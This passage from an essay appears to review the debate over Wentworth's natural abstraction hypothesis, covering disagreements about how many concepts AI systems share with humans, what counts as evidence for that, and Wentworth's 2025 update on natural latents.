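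People also disagree about how much overlap counts as having "the same" abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner want translation between systems to be relatively easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's standard is that the bulk of human concepts translate faithfully and robustly into a strong AI's terms, and that the translation isn't extremely long. Neither standard sets a numerical threshold, so if 40% of features match, a skeptic and a proponent can both feel confirmed.

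An AI could model people who use human concepts without using those concepts itself. Wentworth gives the example of an imaginary AI that simulates the world directly as quantum fields. It could predict exactly what a person would say about trees without using the concept of a tree in its own reasoning. A reader asked why that would matter if the AI behaved as though it understood. Wentworth answered that the AI's goal would also be written in its own terms, so if someone told it to improve a company in a way people would accept, its notions of "company" and "accept" might differ from ours in unfamiliar situations. Another commenter added that the problem arises when there is nobody to ask, because the AI then has to rely on its own stand-in for human approval.

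A readout that recovers human concepts from a network can satisfy someone who only needs the AI to model those concepts. Anyone who shares Wentworth's worry needs evidence that the network relies on them in its own predictions and plans, which far fewer experiments provide.

Present networks may also not be capable enough to test the claim. In the same discussion, Wentworth guessed that dangerous AI was about one advance away, and that the advance would be roughly as important as the transformer. If future systems will differ that much from today's, both convergence and divergence among today's networks are limited evidence about them. Without a separate measure of capability, a proponent can't consistently cite current networks when they converge and dismiss them as too weak when they don't.

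The last disagreement is about informal evidence. In the exchange that followed the 2023 review, one of its authors accepted Wentworth's point that academics often do work merely to make a paper defensible, but thought that more precision than Wentworth uses would help find the truth as well as convince others. Both can be right, because Wentworth may have good reasons for confidence from years of examples, while an outsider mostly learns that he is confident. To use invented figures, suppose a careful researcher would be convinced 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Learning that he is convinced would then raise an outsider's belief from 50% to only about 64%. The outsider would learn more from seeing the examples, including those that didn't fit.

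### What had changed by the end of 2025

Wentworth has become more cautious in writing about the mathematics. In 2023, he acknowledged that extending his results to finite systems had been harder than he expected. At the end of 2025, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he wrote that one could reasonably call natural latents the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and that his main focus had moved to finding the next one. One of the open problems he listed was how abstractions are represented, which was also the first gap in the theory that Chan, Lang and Jenner had named.

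The update describes two routes. The first is to start from physical systems such as the gas and ask which summaries suit them. The second is to train networks of several architectures on several datasets and check whether they converge in what they represent and how. Wentworth called the second route "much more wide open" and said he understood it less well. His 2021 plan also involved training networks and looking for abstractions inside them, so Wentworth, the proponent with the most detailed theory, still thinks the main empirical work remains to be done.

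His underlying belief doesn't seem to have changed much. In an early comment, he gave at least an 85% probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure that human values themselves are. In 2024 he gave Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% probability, which suggests similar confidence, though the claim is somewhat different.

Some readers of the 2025 update were unconvinced. One argued that concepts such as love and humor depend on the architecture of the human mind, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, where many separate ideas matter and no single theory is likely to cover them. If the second reader is right, minds could still share most of their concepts, but for thousands of unrelated reasons. The natural abstraction hypothesis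 would then be roughly right about agreement, but natural latents would explain only a small part of it.
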